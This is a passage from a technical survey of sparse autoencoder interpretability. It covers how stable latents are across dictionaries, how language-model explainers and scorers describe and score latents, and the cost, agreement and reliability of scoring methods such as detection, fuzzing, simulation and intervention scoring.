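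### Which results really conflict

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, which all these groups use for at least some comparisons. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions, a latent that combines them equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "blue". Peng and colleagues could therefore count it as a surviving "blue" latent, while Leask and colleagues would count it as a combination. So a matching direction between a small dictionary and a larger one is weak evidence that the concept has survived.

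Comparing firing patterns is a better test. If a third of blue things are squares, the activations of a "blue square" latent and a "blue" latent would correlate at only about 0.58, so a threshold of 0.7 would not count them as a match. With that threshold, 60% of Gemini latents and 66% of Nemotron latents at size 4,096 still had a match in every larger dictionary, so most of the persistence is real.

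The direction test seems reliable between runs of the same size. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, matched latents from different runs on Pythia-70M had a median activation correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest candidates.

The type of network may also matter. An embedding summarises a whole text, whereas most other studies use the vector at each token in a language model's middle layers. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next, so for now the 70% figure applies only to embeddings. The results across seeds are similar, however. At 32,768 latents, 54% matched for Gemini and 42% for Pythia 160M, although Paulo and Belrose used the stricter rule for Pythia.

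Both sides also find that common latents are more reproducible than rare ones. In Peng and colleagues' dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. In Pythia-70M, the equivalent figure for stable and unstable latents was only 61%. The closeness of a latent's direction to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary predicted stability better than frequency did. Surprisingly, latents with closer neighbours were more stable.

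Small dictionaries leave out information, as stitching shows and the atomic theory predicts. Larger dictionaries keep many of the common latents and add rarer ones that vary from run to run, so the number of matching latents can grow while their share of the dictionary falls.

Separate runs agree less as $k$ rises, which is harder to reconcile with the atomic theory. If dictionaries mix features because $k$ is too small, raising it towards the right value should make runs agree more. The share of stable latents fell from 62% to 50% in GPT-2 as $k$ rose from 32 to 80, and from 64% to 56% in Pythia-70M as $k$ rose from 64 to 128. Only 3% were stable in Pythia-70M at $k = 256$, but 256 is half the number of entries in the model's activation vectors, and most latents hardly fired. Even in Peng and colleagues' own tests, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 at size 4,096 reduced the share of persistent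 Gemini latents from 73% to 59%, although it also prevented parents from vanishing.

One possible explanation is that smaller dictionaries need a smaller $k$, which Peng and colleagues suggest because raising $k$ to 128 generally reduced persistence most in their smaller dictionaries. Another is that the additional active latents go mostly to rare features, which each run learns differently. Neither explains why the setting that helps parent concepts makes the dictionary as a whole less reproducible.

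The uniqueness theorem does not apply to the unstable region in GPT-2. It requires that different combinations of atoms give different vectors, and three directions in one plane violate that requirement. A network could have well-defined atoms in most of its activation space and no preferred set of directions in the rest.

The clearest disagreement is about combinations. Leask and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to contain more of them, while Peng and colleagues expect combinations to break up into atoms once dictionary size and $k$ are large enough. The Einstein latent supports the first view, since it comes from a large dictionary and resembles a sum of small-dictionary latents. A Gemini latent supports the second. It comes from a small dictionary, mixes mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, and is close to a weighted sum of 17 latents from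 the largest dictionary. Writing one direction in terms of others doesn't establish which are more basic.

Peng and colleagues have some evidence that the combinations do break up. Among the Gemini latents for words starting with "a", the median cosine between decoder directions fell from 0.14 at size 32,768 to 0.01 at size 131,072, as one would expect if the latents had stopped sharing a common component. But $k$ also doubled between those two dictionaries, so the drop could be due to size, $k$ or both. Training meta-autoencoders on large dictionaries that differ only in $k$ would be a more direct test. If the atomic theory is correct, the latents should become harder to decompose as $k$ approaches the right value.

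## How latents are described and scored automatically

The directions in a trained dictionary come without descriptions. A person can describe a latent by reading passages on which it fires and looking for what they share, but nobody can do this for a million latents. Researchers therefore use one language model, the explainer, to write the descriptions, and another, the scorer, to test whether each description can be used to predict when its latent fires.

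*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for single neurons, using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the vast majority scored poorly.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the method to sparse autoencoders and made it much cheaper. They used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, and up to 262,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. The pipeline needs only a record of when each latent fires, so it works the same way for top-k and other designs.

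### From passages to a description

The pipeline has four steps:

1. Run the language model and the autoencoder on 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, and record where each latent fires.
2. For each latent, choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it fires. Mark the tokens on which it fires and list the strength of each activation.
3. Ask the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for a short description of what the examples have in common.
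4. Give the scorer the description and a new set of excerpts, and ask it to predict the latent's behaviour.

Step 1 leaves some latents out. In the larger Gemma dictionary, an average of 15% of the latents in each layer never fired on the 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. Only 5% failed to fire when the passages were 1,024 tokens long, as in training, so many of the latents that never fired were not dead. In the smaller dictionary, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times, which suggests that many of the larger dictionary's extra latents are specific to certain kinds of text.

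The choice of examples in step 2 can change the description a lot. Given only the strongest examples of one Gemma latent, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given examples of all strengths, it added "buffs", in the sense of enthusiasts, and the television character Buffy. The broader description raised the latent's detection score (explained below) from 0.74 to 0.93, but it also shows that the latent responds partly to the letters these words share. A high score therefore doesn't imply that a latent stands for a single concept.

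For another latent, the strongest examples worked better, leading to a description about food and leftovers with a detection score of 0.89. Random examples led to a vague description about prepositions, articles and possessive words, which scored 0.54, close to chance.

Across more than 500 latents, the choice of examples mattered much less. The median detection score was 0.72 with the strongest examples and 0.74 with examples spread evenly over all activation strengths. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were better for ruling out passages where the latent was inactive, but worse for detecting its weak activations. This may be acceptable, since a top-k latent's weak activations are also the most likely to disappear when someone rewords the text.

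Other choices had modest effects. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, and showing it 60 brought no further gain. Descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person had median scores of 0.74 or 0.75, while those by the smaller Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 0.70. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made it slower without clearly improving the results. These are differences in medians, however, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that such choices affect scores more than the design of the dictionary does.

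### Scoring ten passages by hand

Detection scoring tests whether a scorer can use a latent's description to identify the passages that activate it. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages and 100 non-activating ones. They drew ten activating passages from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The scorer saw five passages at a time, in random order, and marked each 1 (activating) or 0 (not activating).

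The table shows a small version of the test for the "buffer" latent, with invented passages and answers. The narrow description mentions only buffers, while the broad one also mentions other separations in space or time, buffs and Buffy.

| Passage | Does the latent fire? | Answer from the narrow description | Answer from the broad description |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a buffer zone along the border" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
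| "rinse the cells in phosphate buffer" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "wrote past the end of the buffer" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "a quiz night for film buffs" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "the final season of Buffy" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "a two-hour gap between the flights" | No | No | Yes |
| "grate the cheese over the pasta" | No | No | No |
| "the senator opposed the bill" | No | No | No |
| "she plays bass in a wedding band" | No | No | No |
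| "prices rose by 3% in March" | No | No | No |

With the narrow description, three "yes" answers and five "no" answers are correct, so its detection score is 8/10, or 0.8. Its precision is perfect, because the latent fires on all three passages marked "yes", but its recall is 3/5. With the broad description, five "yes" answers and four "no" answers are correct, so it scores 0.9, with perfect recall and a precision of 5/6. When half the passages activate the latent, guessing scores 0.5 on average, and descriptions that Paulo and colleagues assigned to the wrong latents had a median score of 0.51.

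The silent passages in the example are easy to reject because none contains a word like "buffer". Real tests have the same weakness when they draw silent passages at random.

### Scores for tokens and scores for passages

**Simulation** is the score that Bills and colleagues used. The scorer reads the description and predicts how strongly the neuron or latent fires on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $p_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

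$$r = \frac{\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}} .$$

A description scores well in simulation if it identifies the right tokens and activation strengths. In practice the score often measures recall better than precision, because researchers usually test the description on the passages that activate the unit most strongly, plus a few random ones. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires on "stop" at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" got a high score even though it is too broad.

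For example, suppose each word is a token and the unit's activations on "please don't stop now" are 0, 0, 8 and 0. The broad description predicts these values exactly, so the correlation is 1. If the test also includes "the bus stop here", where the unit's activations are all 0, the description wrongly predicts another 8 and the correlation over all eight tokens falls to 0.65. Random passages rarely contain such a case. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, points out that a description can also be too narrow, for example if it mentions "stop" only after "don't".

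**Fuzzing** also works at the level of tokens, but the task is easier. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. For a latent about tight ends, a position in American football, the marks should fall on "tight end" rather than on a word like "about". A description can score well by identifying the right tokens, even if it includes little about their context.

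One Gemma latent, described as responding to verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised that "is needed" was correctly marked in a sentence about software. Without the marks, it couldn't predict which of the many sentences with such verbs would activate the latent.

**Surprisal** scoring uses the fact that a relevant description should make a passage easier to predict. For each passage $x$ and description $z$, the scorer computes

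$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z),$$

where $\tilde z$ is the fixed phrase "Various unrelated sentences". If a passage has a probability of $10^{-40}$ after the description and $10^{-42}$ after the fixed phrase, the difference is ln 100, or about 4.6. The overall score is the chance that a random activating passage has a larger difference than a random silent one, so 0.5 is again chance.

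**Embedding** scoring treats the description as a search query. A small embedding model converts the description and the passages into vectors, and the score is the chance that a passage that activates the latent is closer to the query than one that doesn't. This method gives higher scores to descriptions that match the topic of a passage and does badly when a latent depends on a small grammatical detail. One latent that fires on words such as "plus" scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because sentences containing "plus" can be about any topic.

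### Why simulation is too expensive

Paulo and colleagues estimated what each method costs when it uses 100 passages per latent.

| Score | Input tokens per latent | Output tokens per latent | Cost per 100,000 latents, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
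| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Detection needs one short answer per passage, while simulation needs a prediction for each of the passage's 32 tokens. A shortcut lets the scorer make all the predictions in one pass, but it requires the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens in the prompt. Companies that sell access to the strongest closed models did not provide these. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that detection and fuzzing run about 17 times faster than simulation.

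At these prices, scoring a dictionary of 16 million latents, the size of the largest one for GPT-4, would cost about $94,000 by detection with Llama. Simulating one token at a time with Claude would cost about $35 million. Embedding scoring, at roughly $50 per 100,000 latents, would cost about $8,000.

Large dictionaries also make the problem worse because their latents are rarer and more specific. A test then needs more passages where the latent is inactive to show that a description is too broad, and simulation takes a lot of compute for each passage.

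### How well the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed all five scores for the same 800 descriptions. They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages that activated the latents, on a scale from "not related" to a full account of the active tokens. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two measures put the descriptions in the same order.

| Score | With simulation | With detection | With human ratings |
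|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | – | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.44 | – | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

Simulation and fuzzing scores largely agree, as do embedding and surprisal scores (correlation 0.79). Simulation and fuzzing test which tokens activate a latent, whereas embedding and surprisal depend more on what the whole passage is about. Detection scores correlate fairly well with fuzzing, embedding and surprisal scores.

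Fuzzing scores agree best with human ratings, but the rating scale may have favored fuzzing because the top rating was for descriptions that explained the active tokens. Agreement with people also doesn't show that a scorer relies on the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that a small scorer trained without descriptions reached 83% of the score that the same model reached when trained with them.

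Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, because a difference between scores can show what is wrong with a description. A latent for web links with query parameters had a fuzzing score of 0.97 and a simulation score of 0.19. Its description identified links correctly but left out which part of a link activates the latent.

### Latents against neurons

The same pipeline can describe neurons. A neuron usually has some activation on every token, so Paulo and colleagues counted it as active only when it was among the 32 most active neurons on that token. This made neurons roughly as sparse as latents.

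| What the pipeline described | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Latents scored much higher than neurons in both models, and Llama's neurons were barely above chance. A top-k autoencoder with random weights also scored only 0.55 for fuzzing, so training made a large difference in this test. The larger Gemma dictionary scored slightly higher than the smaller one. However, individual latents varied a lot around the medians, and a quarter of those in the larger dictionary had detection scores of 0.63 or less.

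### Descriptions made of token patterns

Testing a description in English requires a language model, so it uses more compute than testing a pattern that a simple program can match against text. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) introduced a way to build such patterns for neurons. *N2G*, an earlier version from the same year, shows a neuron that fires on "except" only when certain other tokens come before it.

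Gao and colleagues used an improved version for the latents of GPT-2 small:

1. Take up to 16 random passages on which the latent fires.
2. Find the shortest ending of each passage that keeps at least half of the original activation. For "I begged them, please don't stop", this might be "don't stop".
3. Replace each remaining token with a blank. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard, which matches any token.
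4. Add a blank at the start to see whether the latent depends on the position in the text.
5. Combine the patterns and test them on text not used to build them. Another 16 activations are enough to estimate recall.

Matching takes so little compute that precision can be measured too. The pattern for one latent, which fires on words such as "Prankster", had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. The pattern for another, which fires on parts of numbers and dates, had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. A person might still recognise what the second latent responds to, but a short list of tokens can't describe it.

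The earlier results came from this method. Its patterns fitted top-k latents better than ReLU latents, and the fit was generally better in dictionaries with more latents and a smaller $k$. Latents in these dictionaries tend to fire on fewer, narrower sets of tokens, which suits a method that can express only simple patterns.

Gao and colleagues also tested how much of GPT-2 the patterns explain. They replaced each latent's activation $a$ with the pattern's prediction $s$, multiplied by $\mathbb{E}[sa]/\mathbb{E}[s^2]$, the scale that minimises the squared error. They then ran the decoder and fed its output back into GPT-2. With this substitution, GPT-2 still predicted text better than a model that uses only the previous token to predict the next. The test gives more weight to latents whose absence would harm GPT-2's predictions, which an average of separate scores does not do.

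*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combines the precision of patterns with the range of English by using language models to write descriptions in a structured language. These descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) instead uses an agent to propose competing descriptions, write prompts that would tell them apart, and revise the descriptions after seeing the results. This improved on descriptions written in one attempt.

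### What a latent does when it fires

The scores so far test whether a description predicts when a latent fires, not how the latent affects the network's output. A latent that fires on full stops could make the next word start with a capital letter or help the network count sentences, and the description "full stops" would fit either way.

The difference matters when people try to change a model's behaviour by turning a latent up or down. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the neuron descriptions that GPT-4 had written for Bills and colleagues. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy": intervening on a neuron had little effect on the concept in its description.

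Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, proposed writing descriptions from a latent's effects. Their simplest method multiplies the latent's decoder direction $d_i$ by $W_U$, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i).$$

The explainer then reads the tokens with the highest and lowest entries in $w$, which the latent most directly promotes and suppresses. Finding these tokens takes one matrix multiplication and no input text. A second method sets the latent to a high value while running the model on 32 short random passages, then lists the tokens whose scores change most. It is slower, but it includes effects that pass through later layers.

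Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions in two ways, using dictionaries that included top-k ones for GPT-2 and Llama. To test whether a description captured the inputs that activate a latent, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate it and five that should not. The description passed if the first group produced higher activations on average. To test whether a description captured the latent's effect on outputs, a judge read three sets of texts, each generated with a different latent amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description.

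Descriptions based on activating examples usually did better on the input test, and descriptions based on effects did better on the output test. For the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right set 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating examples and 57% of the time with descriptions based on the matrix multiplication. Chance is 33%, so neither kind is very reliable. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests. For example, one latent fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would suggest alone.

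Descriptions based on effects can also help with latents that appear dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took Gemma latents with no known activating text and built prompts from the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream latents and 9% of the MLP latents. In most cases, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. Some latents are therefore missing from a set of descriptions only because the sampled text never activated them.

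### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues turned this idea into a score. They let the model continue a prompt $x$ twice, once normally (giving text $g$) and once with the latent turned up (giving text $i$). The score for a description $z$ is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_i\,[\log p(z \mid i)] - \mathbb{E}_g\,[\log p(z \mid g)]\Big],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the scorer assigns to the description after reading the text. If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 2% after the altered text and 0.5% after the normal text, that pair contributes ln 4, or about 1.4.

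Turning a latent up far enough can make the model repeat one word, and that effect is very easy to describe. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues measured strength by how much an intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities, and adjusted how far they turned up each latent so that all the interventions were equally strong.

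One latent in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score is about 0.6. Across latents in that layer, fuzzing and intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated. So some latents that look uninterpretable from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe. Intervention scores were higher in later layers, probably because less computation remains between the latent and the output.

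### How often the two sides match

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that describes what activates a latent, what the latent promotes and how the two are related. They applied it to 250 latents from Gemma 2 2B, and both the input and output descriptions passed the tests for 215 of them.

| Relation | Share of the 215 latents | What activates the latent | What it promotes |
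|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29% | Construction materials | "Mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but related concepts | 64% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No clear relation | 7% | "Progress" and related words | "Whilst", "enquiry" and other British forms |

Liu and colleagues conclude that 71% of these latents have inputs and outputs with different meanings. That figure depends on a strict standard, since many people would call a latent that links tourism to holiday destinations a tourism latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions of 100 Gemma latents by hand and found that 41% were similar, 46% were otherwise related and 13% were unrelated. Both studies suggest that a description based on inputs usually identifies the right subject but often doesn't predict the latent's specific effect.

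The agent uses about 758,000 tokens per latent, roughly 45 times as many as detection scoring, so it is better suited to a few important latents than to a whole dictionary. Liu and colleagues also tried it on 100 latents from Qwen-Scope's top-k dictionaries, where its descriptions scored lower for both inputs and outputs.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes latents without texts or explainers. It compares a latent's encoder direction with the model's token embeddings to see which tokens activate the latent, and uses the decoder direction to see which tokens the latent promotes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder side gave coherent groups of tokens mainly in early layers, and the decoder side mainly in late ones. In Gemma 2, only about a quarter of latents had a coherent group on the decoder side. The rest may do something that a list of tokens can't express,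 such as changing which earlier words the next layer attends to.

### One description, many effects

An output description assumes that a latent has roughly the same effect each time it fires. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on ReLU, top-k and Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. They measured each change against a reconstruction that kept the latent, so reconstruction error did not affect the result.

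In all three designs, few latents had a consistent effect. The effects of latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, tended to vary in only a few ways. The effects of latents that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, varied much more widely. This makes sense because the correct output depends on the word being copied. For such a latent, a description like "helps to copy the earlier word" could be right even if a list of the tokens it promotes on average is misleading.

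Comparing how latents change the model's output can also distinguish ones that otherwise look alike. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) separately measures how similar two latents are in their decoder directions, in when they fire and in how they change the output. Peng and colleagues compared latents between dictionaries only by decoder direction and by when they fire, so latents that matched may still change the output differently.

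Researchers often look for latents to intervene on by checking which ones fire when a behaviour occurs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why this can fail. Running a model on natural text shows how it responds to the activation vectors that the text produces, but an intervention can move the vector in a direction those texts never move it. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the latent most associated with the answer hardly changed this probability, while removing the 23rd most associated latent raised it to 0.403.

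The gradient, which shows how the output responds to a small change in the activation vector, is a better guide. Guo and colleagues tested it on four pairs of models and dictionaries. When removing a latent changed the answer's probability, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that fire only earlier in the prompt.

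A latent may affect a model's output, but not in the way its description suggests. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, found latents in two Gemma 3 models that predict when the model will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Changing these latents altered the model's preference between the answers more than changing random ones did. But it rarely corrected a wrong answer, and the direction of the effect varied with the prompt format and answer order.

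## How far the interpretability scores can be trusted

A detection score of 0.9 means that a scorer used a latent's description to sort 90% of one particular set of passages correctly. The latent may still fire on things the description doesn't name, or fail to fire on things it does, and some of these mismatches don't lower the score at all.

### Descriptions that are too broad

A description can be too broad and still score well. An example is "stop" for a latent that fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines which scores can detect this kind of error. It gives the example of a neuron that fires on photographs of two dogs and a cat, but not on photographs of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

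| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap is the number of photographs that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. Researchers who check only whether the description fits a neuron's strongest examples are measuring recall, so for a neuron that responds to pets, the broader description "animal" scores as well as "pet".

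Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 metrics by corrupting correct descriptions. They either removed half the labels, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or added extra ones, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases, but only five did, including overlap, F1 and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed when the test combined a neuron's strongest examples with random ones, which is how Bills and colleagues chose text for simulation. AUC, the chance that a random active example ranks above a random silent one, also failed, and the surprisal and embedding scores are both AUCs.

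Tests with equal numbers of active and silent examples hide how broad an explanation is, because most latents are silent nearly all the time. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 10,000, and a scorer correctly classifies 90% of active tokens and 90% of silent ones. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the scorer marks 90 of the 100 active tokens as active, but also 99,990 of the 999,900 silent ones. Its precision is 90/100,080, or about 0.09%.

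The same score of 0.9 can also come from a different mix of errors:

| Active tokens accepted | Silent tokens accepted | Score on a balanced test | Precision in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.9 | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 100% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.05% |

Reporting the two error rates separately would help, but a small test can't measure the rate of wrongly accepted silent tokens precisely enough. To reach even 50% precision while accepting 90% of active tokens, the scorer could wrongly accept only about one silent token in 11,000. Even if it makes no mistakes on 100 silent examples, its error rate on them could still be 3%. The problem is less severe for whole passages, because a 32-token passage is more likely than a single token to contain an activation. Even so, a scorer that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of passage would have a precision of only about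 3%.

### Near misses

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, searched for sentences that do not activate a latent but resemble those that do. They found that these sentences were better than random ones at exposing wrong descriptions of the latent. For the "don't stop" latent, this search might find "the bus stop" and "stop the car". The table compares two descriptions of that latent, using invented figures.

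| | "The word stop" | "Stop after don't or can't" |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages accepted | 100% | 98% |
| Random silent passages accepted | 1% | 0% |
| Near misses accepted | 80% | 5% |
| Score with random silent passages | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Score with near misses | 0.60 | 0.965 |

The worse description scores slightly higher than the better one when the passages that don't activate the feature are chosen at random, but clearly lower when they are near misses. The near-miss score still doesn't estimate precision in ordinary text, because near misses are much rarer there than in the test.

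Researchers can also write near misses deliberately. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this for latents that seem to detect reasoning. They argue that training for sparsity can favour simple cues that regularly accompany a behaviour over the behaviour itself, which varies more, so a "reasoning" latent might instead detect words such as "therefore". They insert tokens suspected of activating the latent into text, and use a language model to look for counterexamples. If adding "therefore" to a shopping list activates the latent, the description "reasoning" is too broad.

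### Latents with gaps

A near miss may also be a passage on which the latent *should* have fired, in which case the description loses points for a fault in the latent. Ordinary detection scoring doesn't reveal this fault, because its positive examples all come from passages where the latent fired, and random passages where it didn't fire rarely contain the concept. A latent that fires on only half of all mentions of watermelons could get a perfect score with the description "watermelons".

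The sensitivity test of Tian and colleagues is designed to find such gaps by checking whether a latent fires on new passages modelled on its activating examples. In early trials, adding an automatic description to the examples made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

Across 2,061 latents from a dictionary of about a million, sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with the interpretability score, so one is a poor substitute for the other. When a latent had high sensitivity but a low interpretability score, the low score was mostly noise, and the latent looked interpretable on inspection.

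Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents, but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The difference remained after Tian and colleagues accounted for how often latents fire. In a separate set of smaller dictionaries, sensitivity also fell as the dictionaries got larger for all seven designs, including Matryoshka, which is meant to keep general latents from developing gaps.

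These averages describe only the latents that were easiest to test. Tian and colleagues tested a latent only if it had at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens and at least 90% of those examples still activated it after being shortened. These requirements excluded 51% of latents at the smaller size and 79% at the larger one. The excluded latents activate more rarely or depend on longer contexts, and the study did not measure their sensitivity.

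### Scores that depend on the pipeline

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores depend on choices unrelated to the dictionary. For most experiments they used BatchTopK dictionaries with $k = 160$ for two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 latents in each experiment and changed one thing at a time:

- **Text:** the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code.
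- **Draw:** five random selections of ten examples from a latent's 100 strongest.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** three paraphrases of each description.
- **Autoencoder design:** BatchTopK, Matryoshka or ReLU.

The scorer was always Gemini Flash. The scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether a latent's strongest activations occur on passages that express the described concept. The table shows how much of the variance in each score came from each choice, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

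| Score | Text | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38%, 39% | 50%, 47% | 5%, 5% | 4%, 5% | 2%, 3% |
| Detection | 60%, 46% | 20%, 17% | 11%, 9% | 8%, 13% | 1%, 15% |
| Fuzzing | 48%, 29% | 11%, 8% | 11%, 6% | 29%, 57% | 0%, 0% |
| Purity | 24%, 23% | 63%, 62% | 7%, 9% | 7%, 5% | 0%, 1% |

Autoencoder design accounts for at most 3% of the variance in scores, except in detection on Apertus, where it accounts for 15%, or 11% according to the paper's main text. With either figure, a difference between two papers' scores may have little to do with their dictionaries.

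Some of the large share for text may not be measurement error, because a latent for legal language could really be harder to describe from GitHub code than from Wikipedia. But the scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, both general collections dominated by web text.

The simulation score varies widely with the draw, which is harder to justify. For one latent, five draws produced nearly identical descriptions, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Across all the Pythia latents, the average simulation score was 0.08 with one draw and 0.52 with another, while average detection scores stayed close to 0.6.

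The scores of individual latents can be unstable even when the average is stable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 would mean that every latent kept its score from draw to draw. For detection, the values were 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as expected by chance.

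Some of this instability probably comes from small tests, since each detection score was based on about 20 passages. If a latent's true score is 0.7, chance alone gives measured scores a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.10, about as large as the spread between Pythia latents on the Pile (0.09). With the 200 passages that Paulo and colleagues used, the standard deviation would be about 0.03. The study is therefore stronger evidence against ranking latents with small tests than against detection scoring in general.

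Other measures of dictionary quality have similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) audits *SAEBench* and advises against using two of its measures, one of which tests whether switching off latents removes an unwanted association. The earlier *SAEBench* results about removing unwanted concepts therefore deserve less weight. *SAEBench*'s remaining measures vary more between repeated evaluations of the same dictionary than most researchers assume.

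### Answers that the test gives away

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still contain no information about the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, published in December 2026, Xupeng Chen looked for rules that could pass existing tests without using the description. The main data were 1,001 stored runs of fuzzing, the test with marked tokens, covering 500 GPT-2 small latents on Neuronpedia.

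The code that built these tests marked activating and silent passages differently. In an activating passage, it marked every token with at least 30% of the passage's peak activation, which gave 1.9 marks on average. In every silent passage of a run, it marked the same number of tokens, which was the average number with any activation in an activating passage, rounded up. This gave 3.6 marks on average. In one run, each silent passage had two marks and each activating passage had one, so counting marks was enough to classify all 25 passages correctly.

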